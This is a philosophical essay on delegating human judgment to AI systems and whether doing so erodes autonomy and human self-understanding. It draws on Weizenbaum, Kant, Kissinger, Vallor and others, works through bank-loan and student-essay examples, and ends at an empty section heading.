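# Delegating Human Judgment to AI and Its Effect on Human Self-Understanding

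## What does it mean to delegate judgment to a machine?

Judgment means deciding what to believe or do where no rule settles the matter, and being answerable for the decision. People delegate judgment to a machine when they let an AI system's output settle such a question. A hospital or bank may do this formally, by writing the use of that output into its procedures. An individual is more likely to do it out of habit, for instance by asking a chatbot how to answer a hurt friend and sending whatever comes back.

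Some philosophers, religious leaders, politicians and AI executives fear that delegating judgment to machines, once it is common enough, will weaken people's ability to judge, and with it their ability to revise their idea of what a human being is. This could happen even if no one lost a job or income. Others reply that people have always relied on experts and institutions, and that better advice makes them freer.

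OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily, but neither percentage measures how often employees relied on an AI's answer to make a decision.

### Deciding and choosing, reckoning and judgment

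Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, released ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, in 1966. It imitated a therapist by turning remarks back into questions, so a user who typed that they were unhappy would get a question about why. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* reports that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used ELIZA, and that some colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone. Weizenbaum had thought of the program as a gimmick, and the reaction alarmed him.

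In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is computation, a procedure that someone can write down and a machine can run. Choosing comes from judgment, which can take emotions into account and compare apples with oranges without first turning both into numbers on one scale.

Weizenbaum used the line to argue about which tasks people should keep. *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (Front Porch Republic, 2025) quotes two cases from the book. He thought it was proper to build an autopilot that holds an aeroplane on course. A program that interviews psychiatric patients and writes up their profiles was also feasible, but he asked whether anyone ought to use it. In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and may even get some of them right, so incompetence was not his main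 complaint. He objected that they would decide on "bases no human being should be willing to accept".

The same passage ends with the rule that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The rule is limited to "now" because Weizenbaum based it on the lack of any way to make computers wise. Elsewhere in the book, he argues that computers should never be given work that involves respect, understanding and love, however capable they become, so better machines weaken only his argument about wisdom.

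Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, drew a different line in a 2019 book. *Reckoning and Judgment*, his talk on the same theme, defines reckoning as the calculative rationality that computers excel at. Judgment is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it has to suit the situation. For Smith, a chess program that beats every human player is still only reckoning, and has no stake in there being a world. A reckoning system manipulates representations with no commitment to whether they are accurate, whereas a judge can tell a thing from its representation and cares about the difference. Smith therefore distinguishes kinds of system, whereas Weizenbaum distinguished kinds of task. Smith did not rule out machine judgment in principle, but he thought nothing in AI as then conceived came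 near it.

Smith's standard for judgment is so high that people often fail to meet it too. A loan officer who works mechanically through a checklist, for example, is reckoning. Hobbes thought all reasoning was reckoning, and a utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one that does the most good, may think nothing is missing from a machine that calculates this well. Smith also gave no test for telling which tasks need judgment. A less demanding definition is enough for asking what people give up when they delegate. Judgment here means deciding cases that the rules don't settle and being accountable for the decision.

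### Why written reasons blur both lines

Unlike ELIZA, which gave no advice, large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, produce pages of it. A model given a struggling shop's accounts will set out reasons for and against a loan and then recommend something, in text that reads much like the work of someone making a choice.

Fluent language on any subject used to be decent evidence of a mind. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to Descartes, who thought that using words fittingly across endlessly varied situations was the only reliable outward sign of thought. They argue that language models have made this sign unreliable, so readers now perceive a mind behind text that does not prove there is one. *Language and Thought* (2025) is more generous to the models, concluding that they are the only AI systems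 with substantial success at reasoning across subjects and that people largely use them for this purpose.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a position close to Smith's. It argues that a model's "judgment" is a set of probabilities for the next word, that the model has no values of its own and loses nothing when it is wrong, and that it can defend a conclusion only by generating further plausible text. But a model that predicts words might still be reasoning, just as a person who can be described in terms of neurons might be. The point that the model has nothing at stake is stronger. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) sets out the philosopher Paul Boghossian's view that to infer is to take one's premises to support one's conclusion, and that because this taking is something people do, others can hold them responsible for doing it badly. Some philosophers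 also count mental steps that are much less deliberate as inference. If they are right, a model might infer well even if no one could hold it responsible for its inferences.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) offers a modern version of Weizenbaum's point about apples and oranges, arguing that AI agents cannot recognise when two options share no common scale. A reader would struggle to notice this, because a chatbot will readily write that two options are hard to compare. The limitation is not always a problem. Ordinary software has it too, and a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to the driver would be dangerous. The limitation matters more as systems become more general and work with less supervision.

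So a page of advice is poor evidence of which side of either line it came from. How the person uses the advice is easier to observe.

### Four degrees of delegation, one loan

Suppose a baker applies to a bank for a loan to replace an oven. The bank's rules determine whether she is old enough to borrow, but not whether to lend to someone whose income fell by 10% last year while the council dug up the street outside her shop.

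At the lowest degree of delegation, the loan officer uses an AI system to look up a fact, such as the baker's income in each of the last three years. This is cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid to reduce mental work, and the officer still does the judging. But *Advice from the Oracle* (2018) points out that people lose some control whenever a machine selects which information reaches the person deciding. A summary that includes the fall in income but omits the roadworks already favors refusing the loan.

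The officer can also use the system for a second opinion. He reads the baker's file, leans towards lending, and then has the system assess it. If the assessment is unfavourable, he looks at the reasons and decides whether to change his mind. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes a stricter arrangement from breast-cancer screening, in which one radiologist and one AI system read the images independently and a flag from either sends the patient for more tests. The radiologist has no contact with the system and so still judges every scan unaided.

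The third degree is acceptance by default. The system recommends refusal, and the refusal stands unless the officer objects. The officer can agree with one click but must explain any disagreement in writing. An officer who clicks is showing deference, because he adopts the conclusion on the strength of its source without weighing the reasons himself. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a reposted Council of Europe report from 2018, describes how people may rubber-stamp a computer's decisions because they lack the time, context or skill to do anything else, or because following the computer can reduce their own responsibility. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, also encourages acceptance, as penalties sometimes do. Buijsman and colleagues cite NarxCare, a system that predicts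 whether a patient who requests opioids may be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and risk their licences, so their authority to decide is mostly nominal.

Finally, the bank can take the officer out of the process. The system approves or refuses the loan, and the baker gets a letter. People still made judgments earlier, about which past loans the system should learn from and how much risk to bear, but nobody judges the baker. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book of experiments with 5,904 participants, reports that delegating work to AI tends to concentrate responsibility higher up the chain of command, so responsibility for a bad refusal would probably fall on whoever approved the system. Some laws entitle people to a human decision in such cases, so it matters whether an officer who only clicks "agree" has made one.

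The shift from treating a machine's judgment as a second opinion to accepting it by default deserves the most attention, because it can happen without anyone deciding on it. A bank officer with forty files a day could make that shift within a month while the bank's written procedures stayed the same.

### Outputs that describe and outputs that evaluate

How much judgment the officer hands over also depends on what the system produces. "Income fell by 10%" is a description that anyone can check against a tax return, while "untrustworthy" is an evaluation. A trust rating already contains some of the judgment, though an officer who looks it up may feel that he is only looking up a fact.

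Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, further divides evaluative outputs into thick and thin, using the example of a system that classifies images. "Man" and "black bag" are descriptions. "Suspicious" is a thick evaluative term because it both describes someone (alone, loitering, in a ski mask) and condemns them. "Bad" is a thin one because it condemns while describing almost nothing. Robbins would restrict machines to description. The system could label a man "loitering" and "solitary", but a person would have to decide whether he is suspicious. Otherwise, Robbins argues, people lose control over which facts justify a verdict. The later article *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) adds that nobody can say how effective an evaluating machine is, because there is no record against which to check a label like "untrustworthy".

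As a general rule, this would forbid much of what people ask chatbots for. It is also hard to keep predictions separate from verdicts. An estimate that the baker has an 8% chance of default is a prediction, and the bank can test such predictions over thousands of loans, but a busy officer will read it as a verdict. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) offers a finer division. Prediction concerns what is likely to happen, and evaluation concerns how a case does against some criterion. Organisational judgment is working out which grounds matter and what to conclude from them, and authorisation is deciding whether those grounds are enough to commit the money. A system can score the baker's file perfectly against the bank's criteria without establishing whether those criteria are the right ones.

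When a word has several legitimate meanings, choosing one also means choosing the criteria for a judgment. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, examine what happens when a model settles on one meaning of a term such as "qualified" or "hate speech" and so bypasses the argument people would otherwise have had. In 2023 an Iowa school district, faced with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue and did not review each book by hand. "Creditworthy" is also ambiguous. It can mean able to repay or in the habit of repaying, and the baker with the roadworks may be one and not the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful, but the officer may never learn that there was a choice.

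### How a machine differs from a doctor or a benefits office

People constantly delegate judgment to other people and institutions. Patients take the pills their doctors prescribe, clients sign documents their lawyers drafted, and benefits offices settle thousands of claims from people their staff will never meet. If these cases are tolerable, delegating to AI is worrying only if it has some feature they lack.

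Delegating judgment to a machine may differ from delegating it to a person in scale. A loan officer with a prejudice against bakeries affects the applicants at one branch, and a baker he rejects can try another bank. If both banks use a model with the same prejudice, she faces it at both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues stress that models are cheap and always available, so people bring all kinds of questions to one system, and any slant in it affects all the answers. A government department also works at scale, but its decisions usually have recognisable procedures, identifiable authors and a route of appeal, which a model's answer typically lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest that people use a human's answer as input to their own thinking but treat a model's polished answer as final. They are rightly cautious about the claim regarding human answers, since many patients treat a doctor's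 word as final.

AI can also advise on almost any subject. Someone who defers to a doctor about pills still has to make their own judgment about the lease on a flat, or find another adviser, but they can ask the same chatbot about both. Trust formed on one question can then carry over to another where the system has not proved reliable, and no professional boundary prevents this.

Human professionals are also answerable for their judgments. A doctor can lose a licence, and a client can sue a lawyer. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) observes that designers can attach an extremely high penalty to an action in software, but the machine will still not experience the consequences as a person would. It concludes that moral and legal responsibility must stay with the people and organisations that develop and use the system. The baker then has someone to complain to, but once the bank has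 removed the officer, it cannot give her a person who weighed her case and can explain the result. In this respect, relying on AI is very different from relying on a doctor, but quite similar to dealing with a badly run benefits office.

### Autonomy and self-understanding

Philosophers usually describe what people could lose by delegating judgment as autonomy. Autonomy means deciding by one's own values and reasons and being able to reflect on them. Buijsman and colleagues give the two conditions for autonomy on which most accounts agree. Competence covers the mental capacities used in practical reasoning, such as planning and self-control. Authenticity requires that a person's motives and values are their own, free of distortion or illegitimate outside influence.

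The loan officer's competence suffers if he cannot tell a sound recommendation from a faulty one. Radiologists learn the known ways an MRI scan goes wrong and can stop when a patient breathes at the wrong moment, but most AI systems come with no comparable warning signs. The loan officer may also lose skill through lack of practice, which is known as deskilling. His authenticity suffers if, after a year of reading recommendations biased against the self-employed, he has absorbed the bias without noticing. Buijsman and colleagues treat awareness as a minimum condition for authenticity, because people cannot judge whether a change in their values fits who they are unless they can find out about it.

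They do not think every loss of autonomy matters. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be no worse off if she writes better code with help, and dependence in a small task often allows more freedom in a larger one. They consider losing control over one's decisions and values much more serious than losing the ability to do mental arithmetic. It is less obvious where lending to bakers falls between the two, and the answer probably depends on how much of it the officer regards as his own.

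That last point concerns self-understanding, which can be personal or shared. Personal self-understanding is someone's view of their own abilities, values and responsibility. An officer's self-understanding has changed if he used to think of himself as a good judge of people and now thinks of himself as someone who forwards the result.

In the shared sense, self-understanding is a society's view of what human beings are. When psychiatrists proposed to use programs like ELIZA with patients, Weizenbaum asked what image of the patient a therapist could have if he saw himself as "an information processor following rules". If a whole profession came to think that way and its patients came to agree, the shared view would have changed. The New Republic quotes Weizenbaum's claim that tools "instruct man about his own identity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence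 and Robotics* gives a reason to expect this of AI in particular, since the project is to build machines with the features central to how people see themselves, as thinking and feeling beings. Freire and colleagues use the word mechanomorphism for attributing machine-like properties to things that are not machines, and argue that people who get used to treating machines as human may come to regard humans as machines. The personal and shared views can change separately, and the officer may well lose faith in his own ability to judge people while everyone around him still believes that people have that ability.

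## Why might delegating judgment change what people think they are?

A loan officer could accept every AI recommendation and still think of himself, and of human beings, exactly as he did before. Anyone who worries that delegation will harm human self-understanding therefore has to explain how handing over judgments changes people's view of who they are. Immanuel Kant offered one explanation long before computers existed, and Henry Kissinger, Shannon Vallor and Sasha Mudd have offered others with AI in mind. All of these explanations mix claims that evidence could settle with claims about what is worth having. It helps to separate the two, because no experiment can show that thinking for oneself is valuable.

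### Kant and the comfort of being guided

Kant's 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?* defines enlightenment as a person's emergence from "self-imposed nonage". Nonage is the legal condition of a child who needs a guardian, and another translation, *An Answer to the Question*, uses "immaturity". Kant meant the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He called it self-imposed when people have enough understanding but lack the courage to use it. Such people, he wrote, rely on a book to think for them, a pastor to act as their conscience and a physician to prescribe their diet, and tell themselves, "I have no need to think, if only I can pay."

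Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Adults ought to use their own understanding without another's guidance, as far as they are able.
2. Many who are able to do so prefer guidance, because it is comfortable.
3. People who accept guidance for long enough become unable to do without it, and come to think it dangerous to try.
4. AI systems offer guidance on almost any question at almost no cost.
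5. So AI will leave more people unable to think for themselves, and convinced that they never could.

The claim about long guidance connects delegation with self-understanding. Kant compared the immature to toddlers on leading-strings, the straps once used to hold up children learning to walk. Their guardians warn them that walking alone is dangerous, though a few falls would teach them how. In time they grow fond of the straps. A loan officer who has clicked "agree" for two years may likewise feel uneasy when the system goes down and he has to decide a file alone. He could easily take this as proof that he was never much good at judging people, when he is only out of practice.

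*Our king, our priest, our feudal lord* applies Kant's definition to a drive through Marseille. The driver, hot and tired, followed the navigation app Waze straight on into a construction site instead of taking a friend's advice to turn right. The example illustrates laziness well but lost independence poorly, since turning right would also have meant following someone else's directions.

The anecdote shows the problem with taking Kant's rule literally. Nobody can do without guidance. Children learn to reason from adults, and even a well-read patient cannot check most of what a doctor tells her. Kant's definition partly allows for this, because a patient who cannot read a scan lacks understanding rather than courage. He also allowed more obedience than his motto, "Dare to know", suggests. He thought an army officer must follow orders and a citizen must pay taxes, as long as both are free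 to publish their criticisms as scholars addressing the reading public. By that standard, a loan officer who follows a scoring system at work is not immature if he can still see its flaws and criticize them in print.

A more defensible premise would be that adults ought to be able to weigh guidance and reject it. This premise allows asking a chatbot for a second opinion but counts against accepting its answer by default. It is still a claim about value, and some people hold it as a creed. Weinberg (2026), in *Humanist Gets Religious Exemption from Using AI at Work*, reports that David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, secured the exemption under Title VII, the US law against discrimination at work. Durman believes that "our capacity to think and reason for ourselves is worth protecting", although he also objected to AI's effects on jobs, art and the environment.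 The claim that readily available guidance makes people incapable is empirical, and Kant offered no evidence for it beyond what he observed in his neighbours.

### Knowledge without understanding

Kant worried about people who could understand but didn't try, whereas Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, worried about results that nobody could understand. At a conference, Kissinger had heard a speaker describe a program that was teaching itself the board game Go. That program, AlphaGo, later beat the world's best players with moves that no human had conceived.

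Kissinger (2018), in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, observed that every age had its own way of explaining the world. The Middle Ages used religion, the Enlightenment reason, the nineteenth century history and the twentieth ideology. He asked what would become of human consciousness if AI surpassed its power to explain. He developed the argument in two essays for The Wall Street Journal with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at MIT. Together the three pieces support this reconstruction:

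1. Since the Enlightenment, people have regarded reason as their main means of explaining the world, and have based their idea of their own role on it.
2. Their confidence lasted because knowledge and understanding grew together, in steps that others could test and teach.
3. AI produces knowledge without such steps.
4. So a society that depends on AI will know more without understanding more, and will need a new account of what human beings are.

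*The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI* (The Wall Street Journal, 2021) cites AlphaZero, which developed an unfamiliar style of chess by playing against itself, and halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found in 2020 by having AI model millions of compounds. It then asks, "But if AI 'thinks,' what are we?" *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023), by the same three writers, extends the argument to language models, which give answers without showing how they reached them. It expects that people who use such systems will have to accept some effect "on our self-perception". It also draws on quantum theory to suggest that fast machine observation might alter reality itself. This misreads the physics, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

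Kissinger and his co-authors oversimplify the history. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and this didn't damage anyone's idea of humanity. Most people also understand very little of what their society knows. Kissinger and his co-authors could answer that in the past somebody usually understood a discovery, or expected to before long, and that AI may make it normal to rely on discoveries that no one understands or expects to understand soon.

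That answer is a prediction, and Kissinger left room for doubt in 2018 when he asked whether AlphaGo's moves were beyond the human brain, or whether people could learn them now that a machine had demonstrated them. If players can learn them, people will come to understand what they at first only knew to work, as happened with aspirin. The 2023 essay described Enlightenment knowledge as both testable and teachable at each step, but AI can produce results that are testable without being teachable. A laboratory can check that halicin kills bacteria even if nobody can explain how the model picked it out. How often people will later find the explanation is an empirical question.

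*Wisdom beyond AI doom and acceleration*, TechTalks' review of the book by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, raises another objection to the argument that AI's ability to think should make people question who they are. It argues that a program that wins at chess threatens human identity only if humans are chess programs. Humans also have bodies, goals and passions, and the review cites David Hume's view that reason serves the passions.

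This is persuasive as an account of human beings, but Kissinger's premise is about what a culture believes about itself, and losing a mistaken belief can still shake a culture badly. The review does expose a gap in his argument. If people were never mainly reasoners, losing that self-image might do them good. Kissinger can call it a loss only if people are better off seeing themselves as the ones who explain the world, and he never argues that they are.

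### Making oneself by choosing

Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who previously worked at Google as an AI ethicist, starts from choice and not from explanation. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*, a review of her 2024 book of that name, traces the idea to the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. He used the word autofabrication for the task of creating oneself. Her argument has two branches, one about what people do and the other about how they talk:

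1. People have no finished nature, and make themselves by choosing.
2. They learn to choose well through practice.
3. Automated reasoning takes away occasions for practice.
4. Talk of "superhuman" AI encourages people to identify a mind with its performance on tasks.
5. So people lose some of their skill at making themselves, and also their belief that they are the kind of being that does so.

Vallor calls the first loss moral deskilling. Comment's *Seeing AI, Seeing Ourselves* quotes her as writing, "We acquire virtues by doing." A manager who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague's padded expenses may well get good advice, but she misses a chance to practise deciding for herself. The chatbot is also trained on what people wrote in the past, which is why Vallor compares AI to a mirror. According to Lee's (2025) review of her book, her central worry is that people may mistake a projection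 of what humans have been for an account of what they could be.

The argument about how people talk about AI goes back to a conference in September 2023, where Vallor questioned Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns that people may lose control of superhuman systems. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls asking how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She shared much of Bengio's concern about dangerous systems but objected to the word "superhuman".

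She makes a similar complaint about "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. She told Nautilus that the term used to mean a machine that had everything a human mind has, until Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, redefined it as a machine that can do all the economically valuable tasks humans do. After her talks, audience members tell her that human minds only match patterns too. They are comparing people to machines, as Weizenbaum feared therapists would.

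An economic definition can govern how people treat whatever it measures, even if it is harmless as a definition. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) replies to Vallor, roughly, that these terms are technical and nobody should read a theory of humanity into them. Engineers have measured engines in horsepower for over two centuries, and no one thinks the unit captures what a horse is. Yet horses largely vanished from city streets once engines pulled better, because their owners had paid for pulling power.

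Vallor told Nautilus that AI systems only recirculate human patterns with slight variations, which is hard to reconcile with the months of AI achievements in mathematics that Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* describes. But her argument about practice does not depend on this claim, because the manager would have had no practice even if the chatbot were wiser than any human adviser.

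A harder problem for Vallor is that choosing what to delegate is also a choice. Someone who lets AI plan his meals and handle his tax return so he can spend his evenings learning the cello is making himself into a cellist. Vallor would agree, since she describes tools as instruments of human liberation and wants AI to advance. But then she needs a way to tell the choices that form a person from those that only take up time, and her premises do not provide one. People will draw that line according to what they value. Her starting point is also philosophical, and a Catholic who believes that God gave human beings their nature would reject it, though he might still share her worry about the manager. A few remarks from an audience don't settle the empirical question of whether words like "superhuman" lower people's opinion of themselves.

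### The student essay and the output standard

The horses were in trouble because their owners valued them for one product. Mudd, a philosopher at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, argues that institutions are starting to value human thought in the same way. The output standard is the practice of judging thinking purely by how well its products perform. Mudd's paper "Beyond Technocentrism" appeared in the Canadian Journal of Philosophy in November 2026, and SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026) sets out its argument.

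1. Institutions increasingly apply the output standard to learning, writing and inquiry.
2. Machines can match more and more of the products.
3. Under the output standard, an activity looks dispensable once a machine matches its product.
4. But these activities also form the people who do them, and the product does not reveal whether this has happened.
5. So institutions that keep the standard will discard practices that people need in order to become capable of judgment.

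Mudd traces the standard to engineering, where designers need some measure of success and so call a system intelligent to the extent that it achieves its goals. Mudd considers this harmless in engineering, but argues that it is a mistake to treat it as a complete account of intelligence, and dangerous for schools and employers to reorganise themselves around it.

Suppose a first-year student has a week to write an essay on whether juries should decide complicated fraud trials. She begins in favour, because she thinks ordinary people recognise dishonesty when they see it. Midweek she reads about jurors who could not follow the accounts, and her argument no longer holds. She considers switching sides, then decides that independent experts could explain the figures to the jury. Her tutor asks who would appoint the experts, and she has to think again. Her flatmate submits an essay that a chatbot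 wrote on the same question. It also proposes independent experts, and both essays get 68%.

Mudd describes four steps by which an institution comes to see no difference between a student who spends a week on an essay and a flatmate who delivers one before lunch. The university first sets the mark as its benchmark. It then describes the activity by its product, so that "writing an essay" comes to mean delivering 1,500 words. The student's week now looks like waste, which gives a reason for substitution. Finally, the results seem to confirm the arrangement, because the university measures only essays, and the essays are fine.

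The mark does not measure what Mudd calls formative value, about which she makes three claims. People acquire rational capacities only by exercising them, as the student did when her argument failed. Judgment develops when people give reasons and answer criticism, as the student did with her tutor. Doing this repeatedly over several years produces a settled character, including habits of attention and a tolerance for being wrong. The flatmate has an essay about juries but has gained none of this from it. Mudd writes that "output equivalence should not therefore be taken to entail normative substitutability". A machine's ability to produce the essay does not by itself make it acceptable for the student to skip writing it.

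Mudd's earlier writing relied partly on a contrast between people and machines. In a column for Prospect, she argued that humans explain things while AI only finds statistical patterns, and the abstract of her conference paper *From Technocentrism to Humanism* calls human intelligence "inherently spontaneous". The argument about outputs does not depend on this contrast, because the flatmate would have missed the same practice even if the chatbot had understood juries better than the tutor does.

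A defender of the output standard can accept nearly all of this and reply that the university measured the wrong output. A degree is meant to produce a person who can argue, so the university should examine both students without a chatbot. The flatmate would do badly, and the output standard would correctly distinguish the two students. Mudd answers that practising is part of learning itself, not just a means to a skill. Suppose a pill could give the flatmate every ability and habit the student had acquired. If nothing would then be missing, Mudd's complaint is about poor measurement; otherwise, it is a claim about value that no exam could confirm. Her argument keeps most of its practical force in either case, because no such pill exists and people still learn to argue mainly by arguing.

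Arguments of this kind also risk proving too much. Aylsworth and Castro argued in 2024 that students owe it to themselves not to have ChatGPT write their humanities essays, because writing them cultivates their humanity, meaning the capacity to set and pursue ends. Martin Sticker criticised the argument in *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*. Aylsworth and Castro (2026) reject his objection in *Using AI, Using Humanity*, where they take him to be saying that their argument absurdly implies that every student should specialise in the humanities. Mudd's argument has a similar problem, because almost any activity shapes the person who does it. Reading paper maps, for example, trained patience and a sense of direction, but few people feel obliged to keep doing it.

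In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2026) says technology can displace human cognitive labour, which is harmful, enhance it, which is beneficial, or replace it, which is neutral. Her examples include the alarm clock and the knocker-upper, who woke people for a living. On Mudd's view, the flatmate's essay is a case of displacement. But to show that an activity is displacement, someone has to say which capacities matter and find out whether people still acquire them in other ways. Universities were also judging students by their finished essays long before chatbots existed. A good essay used to be fair evidence that someone had done some thinking, and AI has made it harder to keep judging by the finished work because it weakens that evidence.

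### Thamus and the price of writing

Plato's *Phaedrus* contains a similar objection to writing. Socrates tells how the god Theuth offered writing to King Thamus of Egypt as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus objected that people would rely on external marks and stop exercising their own memory. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, thinks Thamus was partly right, because writing did reduce the need for some kinds of memory. But Thamus did not foresee that writing would also make it possible to develop arguments over hundreds of pages and to compare ideas written centuries apart. Bjerre concludes that people notice at once when they stop doing a mental task themselves, but are much slower to see what becomes possible afterwards.

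The comparison with writing supports less optimism than it might seem to, because literate societies did change their view of themselves and stopped treating a huge memory as a large part of wisdom. Writing is therefore evidence that handing over a mental task can alter self-understanding. It also counts against the assumption that such a change must be a loss, since hardly anyone now regrets this one.

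Kant listed a book first among the guardians that keep people immature, because it could do a reader's thinking for him. On his view, the division between writing that only stores thoughts and AI that produces them is too neat. But he also thought that enlightenment depended on people being free to write for a reading public. Writing could therefore keep readers immature or help them grow up, depending largely on whether they argued with what they read.

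Unlike a book, a chatbot can respond to questions. Plato's Socrates complained that a written text, when questioned, only repeats itself. Bjerre thinks AI improves on writing in this respect, because he can put an argument to a model, reject its reply, change a premise and try again. Footnotes2Plato's *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence* starts from the same fact and reaches the opposite conclusion. Thamus also feared that readers would seem wise without being wise, and a text that responds to questions can help them seem so on demand. It may also tempt people to think their own thoughts merely repeat training data. Both descriptions fit actual users. The student would probably have found the problem with the experts sooner if she had asked a chatbot to attack her case for juries, while her flatmate used the same system to avoid forming a case at all.

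### Answering for work one did not do alone

Bjerre argues mainly against the idea that any work a machine does must be subtracted from the human share. Zenia Stampe, Denmark's culture minister, applied this idea on television when she concluded that the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg had not written his autobiography himself because he had used AI while writing it. Bjerre replies that no one writes alone. He draws on the French critic Roland Barthes to point out that authors use a language they did not invent and concepts they inherited, with help from teachers and editors. He also takes from Michel Foucault the idea that an author's name is a way of attributing a text to someone who can be called on to answer for it. On this view, an author is the person who can answer for the work, however much help they had.

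Others have reached similar positions. According to an article abstract in Foucault News (2026), "AI authorship" is a category mistake, and identifiable people must remain answerable for what AI helps to write. Weinberg (2026), in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?*, discusses the philosopher Kyle van Oosterum's principle that writers may ask a language model for any help they may ask of a person, other things equal. Writers may have a model transcribe interviews, challenge a thesis or check facts, but they remain responsible for any errors and may not take credit for an article it wrote.

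If Bjerre is right, delegation need not change what people think they are, because they can still see themselves as responsible for the result. As evidence that people can still exercise judgment when they have help, he cites a 2026 study of 70 clinicians working through diagnostic cases. They averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when AI gave a second opinion after their own initial judgment, and 85% when AI went first and they evaluated its assessment.

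These results show that doctors can diagnose better with AI, at least on test cases in what Bjerre himself calls a hypothesis-generating study, but not that their own judgment was unharmed. Citing diagnostic accuracy against Mudd assumes that judgment should be assessed by its output, which she disputes. The best score also came from the arrangement that gave clinicians the least chance to form their own view first. The results don't establish whether they would still reach 75% unaided after a year of working that way.

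*The Decision No One Authored* describes a thin kind of answerability, in which an institution can trace a decision to a person who never exercised the judgment behind it. Fluent systems make this easy, because people can keep full power to intervene and still accept work they had no part in authoring. The flatmate is answerable in this thin sense because the university can fail him, but he could not answer the tutor's question about who appoints the experts. Bjerre needs a fuller kind of answerability, and he accepts that AI does harm when it erodes people's capacity to understand, evaluate, redirect and answer for their work. Mudd holds that people develop this capacity by answering for what they think. The two are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, and much of their disagreement is about whether people who write with AI will keep the ability to explain themselves.

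Another criticism is that Bjerre's definition is too strict. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, bars AI systems from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* accepts that they cannot, but argues that scientific authorship does not require it, and a 2024 post on Practical Ethics makes the same objection. Bjerre's account probably suits a memoir better than a scientific paper, where a specialist may have contributed one measurement and be unable to defend the rest. The public still seems to regard authorship as human. UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Leah Henrickson and Leo Leppänen repeated a 2017/2018 international survey in 2024/2025 and found only minor changes in this view.

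### After Copernicus and Darwin

People have lost flattering ideas of themselves before. In 1543 Copernicus published his case that the Earth was not the centre of the universe, and in 1859 Darwin published the theory that made humans one more product of natural selection. Sigmund Freud later described both as blows to human self-love, and added his own work as a third. Yet people who accepted that they were descended from apes still held one another to promises and put one another on trial. Their self-image, the argument goes, can also survive a machine that gives good advice.

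People who accepted the science could no longer believe that humans stood at the centre of creation, but they could still take pride in being the only creatures clever enough to discover this. Human pride came to rest on reason, which is why Kissinger thought a reasoning machine would be so unsettling. People may now base their pride on feeling, the body or the mere fact of being human. The Prindle Institute essay notes that Cambridge Dictionary chose "human" as its word of the year in 2026, and finds the timing understandable. Such a change need not be a loss, and the TechTalks review would call it a correction.

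Delegation affects the practice of judging, whereas Copernicus and Darwin changed what people believed and left them to judge the new beliefs for themselves, which they did over decades. A society that had largely given up judging might not notice that its idea of a human being had changed, and would be badly placed to decide whether the new idea was better. For this to happen, people would have to delegate much more than decisions about loans and diagnoses. A bank's staff can still debate human nature after the bank automates every lending decision. But if they use a chatbot to help with loan files, they can also ask it what a human being is, and could come to delegate that judgment too.

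## Is anything lost if the machine judges better?

Critics of delegation often point to machines that get things wrong, such as a loan system with no information about the roadworks outside a baker's shop. This criticism weakens as the machines improve. A harder case for the critics is advice that is reliably better than the recipient's own judgment. If a doctor knows that a system diagnoses her patients more accurately than she does, she would find it hard to justify a misdiagnosis to a patient by saying that she wanted to think for herself.

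Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, and Linda Zagzebski, who works on the theory of knowledge, explained why following a better judge can be reasonable, though neither was writing about AI. Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, accepts that deferring to better advice is often rational, but thinks something can still go wrong when people do it throughout a career.

### Following a better judge

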